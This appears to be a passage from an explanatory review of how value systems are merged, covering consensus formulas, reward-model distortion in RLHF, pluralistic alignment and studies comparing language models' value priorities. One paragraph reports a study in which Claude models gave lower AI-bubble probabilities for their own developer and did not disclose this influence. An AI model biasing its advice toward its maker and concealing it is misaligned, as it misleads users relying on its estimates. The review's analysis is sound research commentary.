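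Researchers identified five values in the explanations: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination. For each participant, they estimated a ranking of the values and a table marking each value as relevant (1) or not relevant (0) to each option.

Lera-Leri and colleagues merged the value systems of 795 participants. Both extremes of p gave useless tables:

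- At p = 1, every entry was 0, because no value was relevant to any option for more than half of the participants.
- At p = ∞, every entry was 0.5, because for every entry at least one person had a 0 and at least one had a 1.

All six options would tie under either table, whatever the weights. With p = 2, the entries are much more informative because each is the share of people who thought the value relevant. For example, 45% connected leadership with the municipality taking the lead, and 40% connected self-determination with residents generating their own energy.

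The rankings of values had a similar problem. At p = 2, cost-effectiveness came first and nature second, with the other three tied. In the egalitarian ranking (p = ∞), all five values tied, so it set no priorities among them. The tie reduced the largest gap between a participant's position for a value and the consensus position from three places to two, and raised the average gap by only 8%.

### Letting agents form their own groups

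Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues object to forcing everyone into one consensus. In their method, each agent has limits on how far it will go from its own scores and weights, and agents form as many groups as those limits require:

1. Link each pair of agents whose value systems are closer than both agents' limits.
2. Have each agent move a little towards the agents it is linked to, while a second force pulls it back towards its original position.
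3. Drop links between agents that are now too far apart, and add links between agents that have come close enough.
4. Repeat, making the pull towards the original position weaker over time, until everyone in each connected group has the same value system.

This method doesn't need a central computer to store everyone's values, which matters if those values are sensitive. It also lets each group interpret the values in its own way, whereas Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, who cluster by learned preferences, use one interpretation for everybody.

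The final value system maximises the group's total utility, which measures closeness to the members' original value systems. For weights, agent i's utility is

−Σ_j ((ω_j − ω_ij) / (1 − ω_ij))²

where ω_j is the group's weight on value j and ω_ij is the agent's own. The denominator makes agents more reluctant to compromise on values that matter a lot to them.

This gives single-minded agents a great deal of power. With two values, the group's weight is an average of its members' weights, in which a member with weight w counts in proportion to 1/(1 − w)² + 1/w². The driver at 0.9 counts for about 101, those at 0.2 for 27 each, and the one at 0.3 for 13. If all five drivers joined one group, they would agree on 0.57, which is even further from the majority than the egalitarian 0.55. If the fifth driver claimed a weight of 0.95 instead of 0.9, the group's weight would rise to 0.81.

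The limits are supposed to prevent this by letting the other four refuse to link with the fifth. Those four would then agree on about 0.21, and the fifth driver would keep 0.9. But the links depend on how close agents are to each other at the time, not on how far each has moved from its starting value. Four agents at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, each with a limit of 0.21, could link in a chain and all finish at 0.5. The two at the ends would each have moved by 0.3, which is more than their limits.

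### Eight groups in one municipality

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on 876 participants in the Dutch consultation. Nobody had asked the participants how far they would compromise, so the researchers set the same limits for everyone, based on the distances between participants. With limits at the lower quartile of those distances, the method produced 45 groups, one of them large and many with only one person. It produced 8 groups at the median, 3 at the upper quartile and 1 at the maximum.

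They prefer the version with eight groups. On average, the weights of two people in the same group were 0.08 apart, compared with 0.25 for the participants as a whole. The groups ranked the options very differently. One ranked becoming a major energy supplier first, and another ranked it last.

This illustrates well what a single consensus can hide, but it is hard to tell how much disagreement it represents. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues don't give the sizes of the eight groups, and becoming a major supplier was the least popular option in the smaller dataset, averaging under 5 points out of 100, so the groups that rank it first may be tiny. The groups' rankings also come from the merged value systems, and could be checked against the points that the groups' members gave each option.

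The researchers report substantially higher utility than with a single consensus. Some of this improvement is guaranteed, because utility here measures closeness to one's own value system. A smaller group's agreement can stay closer to its members' values, and a group of one scores 0, the best possible score. It would be a more demanding test to compare the method with ordinary clustering into the same number of groups, or to ask participants whether they accept their group's agreement.

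### Two groups of countries

The same researchers also divided 36 European countries into groups, getting 11 groups with the tightest limits, 2 with the middle limits and 1 with the loosest. In the two-group result, one group was mostly Eastern European, plus Italy and Portugal, and put more weight on religiosity. The other was mostly Western European and put more weight on permissiveness.

| | Religiosity score | Permissiveness score |
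|---|---|---|
| Eastern group: adoption | −0.62 | −0.38 |
| Eastern group: divorce | −0.37 | 0.15 |
| Western group: adoption | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Western group: divorce | 0.23 | 0.54 |

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues write that the more religious group rates both actions higher, but they appear to have swapped the groups' labels. In Lera-Leri and colleagues' country data, the more religious countries generally rate both actions lower, and the Western countries' averages are very close to the higher set of scores. The table above uses the corrected labels.

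The country data also show that the utility formula gives extreme members a lot of influence. In 17 of the 34 countries that Lera-Leri and colleagues list, most people call religion important. When the formula merges these 17 countries' religiosity scores, Georgia counts for about half of the total because its weight on religiosity is 0.94. The countries' simple average for divorce is −0.16, but the formula gives −0.36, almost the same as the Eastern group's −0.37. The merged view of what religiosity implies about divorce is therefore largely Georgia's.

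### One reward model for people who differ

Companies that train language models on human feedback also merge preferences, usually without saying so. They fit one reward model to everyone's comparisons as if a single person had made them all, then use that model to score answers during training.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) examined the merging of differing values as a problem of "hidden context", meaning that information the reward model doesn't receive, such as who is answering, affects the comparisons. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) offered a proof that a single reward model cannot align a language model with sufficiently diverse preferences, and argued that such a reward model would serve the majority and ignore the minority.

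Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked whether this kind of training even makes people better off on average. They define a method's **distortion** as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means users could get only half the average utility that was possible.

Each user is assumed to choose between answers according to the Bradley-Terry model, with utilities between 0 and 1 as the scores. The gap between two answers' utilities is multiplied by a number β. The higher β is, the more reliably users choose the answer they prefer.

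Suppose 60% of users prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful ones with caveats. The majority's preference is mild: they get a value of 0.3 from a direct answer and 0 from a careful one. The minority gets 0 from a direct answer and 1 from a careful one. Averaged over all users, careful answers are therefore better, at 0.40 compared with 0.18. But if β is 10, direct answers win about 57% of comparisons, so the reward model scores them higher and users get less than half the average value they could. If β is 1, direct answers win only 45%, and the reward model scores careful answers higher.

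Less reliable choices lead to a better result because the mistakes carry information about how much people care. People with weak preferences often pick the "wrong" answer, while people with strong preferences rarely do. When everyone chooses reliably, a mild preference looks the same as an intense one.

Gölz and colleagues show that, with enough data and no limit on how far training can change the model, fitting one reward model amounts to the Borda rule, which ranks each option by the share of its comparisons that it wins. This rule breaks Arrow's second condition. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and everyone always chooses the answer they rank higher. If the data compare only A and B, A wins. If C is added, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 70%, so B comes first, even though nobody has changed their mind and everyone ranks C below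 B. The answers a company happens to include can therefore decide which group's preference prevails.

In the worst case, the distortion of this approach is at least about β for large β. It can grow exponentially with β when training has to keep the model close to its original behaviour, as companies usually require. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats in head-to-head comparisons. Its worst-case distortion is about β/2, and Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee better if each user makes only one comparison.

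These are worst cases, and ordinary data may give much better results. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, calls the standard method "a decent utilitarian aligner". It studies a version that limits extreme rewards, and focuses on the mismatch between the answers people compared and those the model would have given before this training. Haghtalab co-wrote both papers, so the second is better read as a refinement of the first than a rebuttal. The second paper also concerns average utility, and a model can do well on average while serving a minority badly.

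### Separate answers for separate groups

An assistant that talks to one user at a time doesn't need to give everyone the same answer. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example with two equally common types of user. One type gets a utility of 1 from the first answer and 0 from the second, and the other type gets the reverse. Giving everyone the same answer, or the same fixed mix of the two, yields an average utility of 0.5, while giving each type its preferred answer yields 1.

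Their method learns one policy that can respond differently to different groups, which may overlap. Overlap makes the problem harder because a user who is both a nurse and a pensioner can receive only one answer. Training a separate model for every combination of K groups could require 2^K models, most with little data. Their method instead combines what it has learned about each of the user's groups, and the amount of data it needs grows only slowly with the number of groups.

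In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08 with this method and 1.28 with Nash learning applied to everyone together. The training data were simulated comparisons based on the ratings, one per person. Coffee is an easy case because people don't mind what others drink, but the result shows that separate answers can help even with very little data about each person.

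The benefit depends on choosing groups that predict preferences. Brodkey and colleagues prove that if the groups don't, no method can improve on the worst-case limit for a single policy. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer, distortion within that group can approach 1.

Other recent work suggests the same. In *PrefMoE* (2026), increasing the number of annotators from 10 to 100 sharply reduced the performance of a model with one shared encoder, but hardly affected that of a model that could send examples to different specialised parts. *PAFO* (2026) treats a reward model trained on everyone's data as a model of the majority, then trains it further on each minority's data to get specialised versions.

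Some apparent disagreement comes only from how people use rating scales, as with the four friends. *PEBS* (2026) notes that annotators use a 0 to 100 scale differently, and that a model fitted to their pooled ratings describes an average rater who matches no actual person. It corrects for each rater's use of the scale, a much smaller step than modeling separate values for each rater.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes an approach close to a shared grounding with personal weights. The program learns a small set of reward components from everyone's comparisons, and each person's reward is a weighted sum of those components. Unlike safety or fairness, the components have no names, so a person may find it hard to check what their weights mean.

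### When should a group merge its values?

When people can have different outcomes, there is little reason to merge their value systems. A navigation app can send one driver through the city and another along the motorway, and using the same compromise weights for both would make its advice worse for each. The main exception is when there is too little data to estimate each person's weights, so a group average predicts their choices better.

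Many decisions have to be the same for everyone. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that a municipality could adopt different energy policies in different areas if people with similar values live near each other. That might work for rooftop solar panels, but it is less promising for a large wind farm, which people in the next area can see and whose costs the whole municipality may share. The council could still use eight agreements to see which groups an option would disappoint and why, but it would need another procedure to choose the policy.

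*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for an AI agent to act among people with different goals without requiring them to share values. The agent pursues its own task but also considers the effects on each person's future welfare, either on average or for whoever would be worst off. In the paper's example, an agent takes a longer path to avoid Alice's flowers if it gives her welfare enough weight. If it gives her welfare even more weight, it builds a fence, which forces Bob to take the longer path too. Alice and Bob keep their own values, but someone still has to decide how much weight each person's welfare gets.

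The main reason to use a high p is to protect minorities. Abia and colleagues give the example of replacing stairs with ramps, which matters enormously to a few residents and hardly at all to most. With a median, those few could have no influence on the result. But a high p favours whoever is furthest from the others, who may not be the person most in need. A wheelchair user might have fairly ordinary weights, while the most distant resident might be a wealthy person who cares only about low taxes.

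Abia and colleagues also suggest p = 1 when a small group wants to undermine the process, because the group then has little influence on the consensus. The choice of p can therefore be political, since an official who has already seen the data could pick a p that silences an inconvenient group and call the result utilitarian. It would be safer to fix p and each person's influence before anyone knows the results, and then publish the consensus for several values of p.

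Legitimacy is a further problem, even when the computation is sound. In 2023, 137,622 people, about 6.5% of Paris's population, voted on part of the city's budget. Abia and colleagues argue that a value system representing all residents could correct for such low turnout, and they cite research in which budgets based on both the votes and a value system largely satisfied participants and non-participants. But residents who didn't vote haven't approved the software's estimate of their values either. They should at least be able to see and correct that estimate.

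Deliberation, in which people discuss the decision and try to reach an agreement, lets them explain what they mean by a value, hear arguments they hadn't considered and accept a compromise voluntarily. In the park and library example, Ana and Ben would soon discover that they want the same building.

It also has serious weaknesses. Abia and colleagues list pressure to conform, discussions that push people towards more extreme positions, and results that depend on who takes part. It takes a lot of time, and the people who can spare that time may not represent everyone else.

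A council could use deliberation to settle what the values mean and a formula to combine the weights. Abia and colleagues cite evidence that discussion can lead people to agree on what they are disagreeing about, even when they don't agree on the answer, and that this makes their views easier to combine. If the residents of Súdwest-Fryslân decided that their dispute was really about cost and landscape, and agreed on how each option scored on both, majority voting could no longer produce a cycle, though those who cared most about the landscape might still lose the vote.

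## Do AI agents differ in their values, and what happens when they interact?

Residents who can't spare the time to deliberate could in principle send software agents to do it for them. The result would depend on whose values the agents acted on, and there are three rather different cases:

- An agent can carry its user's value system, as a navigation app does when it stores a driver's weights. Disagreements among such agents should come from their users.
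- A researcher can tell a language model to play someone with given values, such as a religious farmer. Disagreements then depend on how well the model plays the part.
- A model that nobody has told what to value may still favour some values over others because of how its developer trained it.

### Agents that carry their users' values

Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, argue that multi-agent systems suit value alignment because people's values differ and agents can negotiate. They also warn that one abstract value can support opposite judgements, as when people on both sides of the gun debate appeal to security. Suppose one user supports a factory because it provides jobs and another opposes it because it pollutes. If their agents recorded only that both users care about the community, they would detect no disagreement to negotiate.

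A model's own leanings can also affect its answers. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues studied how models answered users who asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop and mentioned that they might invest in an AI company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when it was Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, and mostly didn't disclose that the choice of company had influenced their answers.

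A bias like this affects the scores but not the weights. If a user gives financial safety a weight of 0.8, the agent could store that weight correctly but multiply it by a skewed risk estimate. A user who checked only the weights would miss the bias.

### How often do leading models disagree?

The largest test of models' own priorities is by Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. Model specifications are documents in which companies set out how their models should behave. The researchers looked for requests that bring the principles in them into conflict:

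1. They took 3,307 values that earlier research had found in conversations with Claude and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a language model wrote a user request that forces a trade-off. In one, the user wants to tell a company's board that moving to the cloud is certain to halve its IT costs, with no caveats.
2. They added versions in which the user clearly leans towards one of the two values. This produced over 410,000 requests, from which they identified about 300,000 distinct ones.
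3. Twelve models answered: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.
4. For each request, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it). The researchers used this range to score the twelve answers on both values.

They measure disagreement by calculating the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each of the two values and taking the larger one. If it is at least 1.5, at least two models must differ by three points or more on that value.

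On more than 220,000 of the 300,000 requests (about 73%), at least one pair of models disagreed significantly. On more than 70,000 (about 23%), most of the models diverged.

With twelve models, and so 66 pairs, the first figure can be high even if each model rarely gives an odd answer. If each model had an independent 10% chance of giving an odd answer to any request, 72% of requests would get at least one. The 23% figure is much harder to explain this way. Neither figure estimates how often models disagree in ordinary use, because the requests were designed to cause conflict.

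### Different priorities or different readings?

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues found signs of both, but they don't say how much of the disagreement each explains.

Models from the same company tended to resemble each other. Claude models more often expressed "ethical responsibility", Gemini models "emotional depth", and OpenAI's models efficiency. Random variation between answers wouldn't produce this pattern, so it is evidence that the models have different priorities.

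In a separate check, three models judged whether answers complied with OpenAI's specification, and their disagreements are the evidence that they read it differently. Each pair of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of answers, and Fleiss' kappa across all three was 0.42.

When a user asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet applied different standards of factual accuracy to the answer. o3 judged it compliant because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged it inaccurate because it left out well-established theories.

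In another case, which is harder to classify, a model refused to rewrite a Holocaust survivor's account in slang and emojis. One judge approved, citing a rule that lets the model push back in the user's interest, while another disapproved, citing a rule that lets users transform their own text. The judges might interpret both rules the same way but disagree about which matters more.

A third possibility is that the specification contradicts itself, so that models trained on it get mixed signals. The judges checked 1,000 requests on which OpenAI's five models disagreed strongly:

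| Judges' verdict on the five answers | Random requests | Requests with strong disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| All comply | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| Some comply | 22.8% | 77.0% |
| None comply | 1.1% | 5.1% |

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues emphasise the last row. Five very different answers should include at least one that is acceptable, so if all five fail, the rules may be at fault. I think the middle row matters more. In 77% of these cases the judges found an acceptable answer, which suggests that the other models had failed to follow the specification.

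Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, split OpenAI's specification into 405 rules and had a language model search for situations in which two rules of equal authority can't both be obeyed. It reported 13, and the researchers confirmed five. In one of them, a user asks a model to add comments to broken code and return only the code. One rule requires the model to change nothing else, and another requires it to produce code that runs.

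Five contradictions seem unlikely to explain tens of thousands of disagreements. However, one contradiction can affect many requests, and this search didn't count vague wording. Xie and colleagues also point out that disagreement is an unreliable guide to flaws in a specification. Models can disagree because of their training or abilities, and a contradiction causes no disagreement if they all resolve it the same way.

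Newer models follow their own company's rules more closely. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* reports that violation rates fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6, and from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2. This should reduce disagreement among models from the same company, but could increase it between models from different companies if their rules call for different behaviour.

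### Do newer models share one set of priorities?

In *Agent-ValueBench*, Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as agents that carry out tasks with software tools. Each of the 4,335 tasks contains a hidden conflict between two values, and the agents are scored on what they do. The researchers conclude that the models largely share one value profile, with some exceptions. On a list of 14 everyday values, for example, privacy ranks in the bottom three for every model, and family loyalty ranks in the top two for ten of them.

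Their published rankings of these 14 values are enough to calculate discordance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 order 10 of the 91 pairs of values differently, a discordance of 0.11. Grok 4.20 and Llama 3.3 70B order 39 pairs differently, a discordance of 0.43, which is close to the 0.5 expected from two random rankings. "One profile" is therefore a poor description of Grok and Llama, though it fits Claude and GPT fairly well.

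Averaging across values makes the models look more alike, as it does with nations. Each model's average score over the 14 values lies between 5.06 and 5.92, but on any single value the highest- and lowest-scoring models are between 1.6 and 4.5 points apart.

*Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) reports 366,120 forced choices by eight models. Four models ranked universalism first and four ranked security first, but all eight had both in their top three. The models again seem to share a common pattern with some real differences, which fits the Community Alignment finding that 21 models leaned the same way while people varied more.

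### Survey answers, choices and actions

A model's priorities depend a lot on how researchers measure them. Benevolence ranked third for seven of the eight models in the forced choices, but Dong and colleagues found it near the bottom when models acted as agents. The two studies used different models and scenarios, so the comparison is rough.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, tested ten models in two ways. The models first answered Schwartz's 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire and then responded to 1,440 questions about concrete conflicts. From the questionnaire to the conflicts, benevolence rose relative to the other values by an average of 0.64 points on a six-point scale and tradition by 0.78, and both rose for all ten models. Conformity fell by 0.99. The questionnaire, which asks about one value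 at a time, was therefore a poor guide to what the models favoured in a conflict.

*Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (Liu, Ghate and colleagues, 2026) tested models on automatically generated conflicts between values. It found that models moved away from protective values such as harmlessness and towards personal ones such as the user's autonomy when the conflicts were presented in open-ended conversations instead of multiple-choice questions.

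The same is true of the software that connects a model to its tools. When Dong and colleagues moved Claude Sonnet 4.6 from a simple setup to the agent system OpenClaw, conformity rose from seventh to second among Schwartz's values. A company that tested the model in one setup and deployed it in another could get an agent with noticeably different priorities.

Instructions change the results too. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues asked models to argue for one side of a conflict, for the other side, or for neither. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the value scored highest when the model argued for it and lowest when the model argued against it. This is useful if an agent is meant to represent a user, but it makes the model's own priorities harder to identify.

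Some preferences are more robust than others. According to *Geometry of Values* (2026), GPT-5-mini favoured justice over autonomy about 70% of the time in all five languages tested. By contrast, two small Llama models answered almost at random and often picked whichever option came first, so a ranking of values calculated from their answers would mean very little.

Models can also behave differently without ranking the values differently. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro fully complied with all 100 requests that involved a conflict of values, while Claude Opus 4.7 fully complied with only 35. Opus asked a clarifying question in 60 of the other 65 cases, and it might have made the same choice as Gemini once the user replied.

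### Can a model play someone with given values?

In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) based 1,238 characters on respondents to the World Values Survey. Each character had a biography, a conversational style and a position on the survey's two main dimensions (traditional versus secular, and survival versus self-expression). Three models played the characters in 3,895 conversations about subjects such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age. Another model judged which values each character had expressed.

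| Model | Expressed the assigned values at first | Changed later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% |

These figures use the stricter of two standards. Most characters had the wrong values from the start and kept them. The second column probably understates the change, because it compares a character's first two conversations with its whole history, which includes those two, and the average character had only about six conversations.

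Moderate characters were especially hard for the models to play. Those who were moderate on both dimensions fell from 19.8% of the group at the start to 13.0% at the end with GPT-4o and 6.6% with Gemma. Many moved towards traditional and survival values. A simulated town could therefore appear more divided than the real one because it would have too few moderates.

Biographies seemed to make GPT-4o worse at expressing the assigned values. Without them, it did so 71% of the time. But Atif and colleagues ran this test on only 82 characters, spread evenly over all the combinations of values. The full group contained more moderates, so part of the improvement may be because the 82 characters were easier to play.

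### Diversity as a property of the whole system

A group of agents can represent each person or culture fairly well and still fail to represent the differences between them. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Alignment*, measured this for 19 cultures and 18 models. They told each agent which culture it belonged to and had it answer 223 questions from the World Values Survey. The distance between agents with answers x and y is

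Div(x, y) = √(Σ_k (x_k − y_k)²) / √(Σ_k Δ_k²)

where Δ_k is the largest possible gap on question k. The system's **value diversity** is the average distance over all pairs of agents, multiplied here by 100. An agent's cultural accuracy, which they call alignment, is 1 minus the same distance between its answers and the most common answers in its culture.

The main test used five agents, one each for Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand. The human answers had a diversity of 44.07. When one model played all five agents, diversity ranged from 20.44 for Qwen2.5-32B to 36.12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models did not consistently score higher. GPT-5.4 scored 25.06, while the older GPT-5-mini scored 31.43.

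Diversity had almost no correlation with cultural accuracy across the 18 models (r = −0.12). With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.56 to 0.37, so a moderate relationship in either direction is still possible.

Agents can be equally accurate but differ in diversity. Suppose the typical answers in two cultures are 4 and 8 on a scale from 1 to 10. One pair of agents answers 6 and 6, and another pair answers 2 and 10. All four agents are two points off, so their accuracy is the same, 0.78. But the first pair has a diversity of 0 and the second has 89, compared with 44 for the cultures.

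Very high accuracy would rule out a large gap between a system's diversity and the human figure. By the triangle inequality, the gap can be at most twice the system's average error. At an accuracy of 0.99 the limit is two points, but at 0.78 it is 44 points, which rules out almost nothing.

### What reduces diversity?

Using one model for every agent is part of the problem. Xu and colleagues evaluated all 1.89 million ways of assigning the 18 models to the five cultures. Mixing models could improve both diversity and accuracy, but the most diverse mixture gained only 1.65 points over a comparable single-model system.

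Choosing more contrasting cultures didn't close the gap either. For three recent models, even the most diverse of 11,628 possible groups of five cultures scored between 29.2 and 35.5. As groups of agents grew towards all 19 cultures, they fell further behind human groups of the same size.

Diversity fell again when agents saw each other's answers before answering a second time. Every system tested lost some diversity, 1.27 points on average, and further rounds never restored it. Accuracy usually rose slightly, but this could happen just because the agents moved towards the middle, without understanding their cultures any better. If the agents that answered 2 and 10 moved to 3 and 9, they would become both more accurate and less diverse.

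This is consistent with the low rates of change that Atif and colleagues found. They counted characters whose values moved into a different category, and a shift of about a point on a 100-point scale would rarely do that.

The human figure of 44.07 may be misleading because it compares the most common answer in each country, and these can differ sharply even when the populations are similar. If 51% of people in one country choose 1 and 49% choose 4, and the split is reversed in another country, the most common answers are as far apart as possible. The measure also leaves out all disagreement within a country, where most of the variation in survey answers lies.

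Random variation also affects the models' scores, by between 7 and 15 points according to Xu and colleagues. If that is the distance between an agent's own repeated answers, it can't simply be subtracted from the measured diversity, because independent errors combine by adding their squares. A measured diversity of 30 with noise of 15 would mean a real diversity of about 26.

The researchers also had agents vote on 13 public projects, such as health and security. A more diverse group spread its votes much more widely than a less diverse one. However, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups represented different cultures, which might explain the result instead of diversity.

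### Communities that write their own rules

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity*, built communities of 4, 10 and 30 agents, all using LLaMA-3.1-70B. They gave the agents Schwartz's values through stories based on 84 ethical dilemmas. Some communities shared one broad type of value, some had a balanced mix, and some had no assigned values. The agents talked freely for 25 rounds, took a short values survey every five rounds, and then each proposed two rules for the community.

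The abstract states that diversity made values more stable and that extreme diversity caused instability, but the paper gives no stability scores to support either claim. Its results section describes benefits that level off as diversity increases, but no point at which they reverse. I would treat both claims as hypotheses.

The paper reports that when agents had no assigned values, nearly 90% of the rules were "Rousseauian", meaning cooperative and based on consensus. When agents had assigned values, 80.3% were Rousseauian and another 15.7% were "Lockean", meaning concerned with individual rights and fair procedures. This comparison shows the effect of assigning agents any values, but isolating the effect of diversity would require comparing the uniform communities with the mixed ones. The Rousseauian majority in both conditions may also reflect the one model that all the agents shared.

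Agents with two neighbouring values, such as benevolence and universalism, produced 20–30% more high-quality rules than agents with one. They also formed more links between clusters, while agents with a single value mostly talked to others like themselves.

A community's stability may depend on which values its members hold as well as on how much they differ. In *Human Values Matter* (2026), emphasising benevolence in every agent made a community more stable, and emphasising tradition made it less stable. Adding a few traditional agents to a benevolent community would change both the average values and their spread, so a fairer test of diversity would compare communities with the same average values but different spreads.

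Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction can magnify models' individual biases, create new ones or overturn individual preferences, and that these effects don't grow in proportion to the number of agents. A developer who tests one agent, or even four, may therefore learn little about how thirty would behave.

### Has anyone checked that the agents share a grounding?

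None of these studies checks whether the agents mean the same thing by each value before comparing their priorities. Most impose a common standard. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues used ranges of answers written by Claude 4 Opus, and Dong and colleagues used lists of behaviours that psychologists had reviewed. This makes the scores comparable but does not solve the identification problem, because a model with an unusual idea of fairness would still look like one that cares little about it.

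The closest thing to a check comes from the three models that judged whether answers complied with OpenAI's specification, because they applied the same text to the same answers. Their rates of agreement imply that all three gave the same verdict on about 58% of answers. Taking the majority verdict on each answer gives the best single set of verdicts, but even that set would match the average judge only 86% of the time. If compliance were a value, no shared grounding could have a coherence above 0.86 for these three models.

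A proper check would be fairly easy to run, because a language model can answer thousands of questions, more than most human volunteers would tolerate. Researchers could ask the models the two types of question that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues ask each agent, about single values and about overall preference, and repeat each question to measure the noise in the answers.
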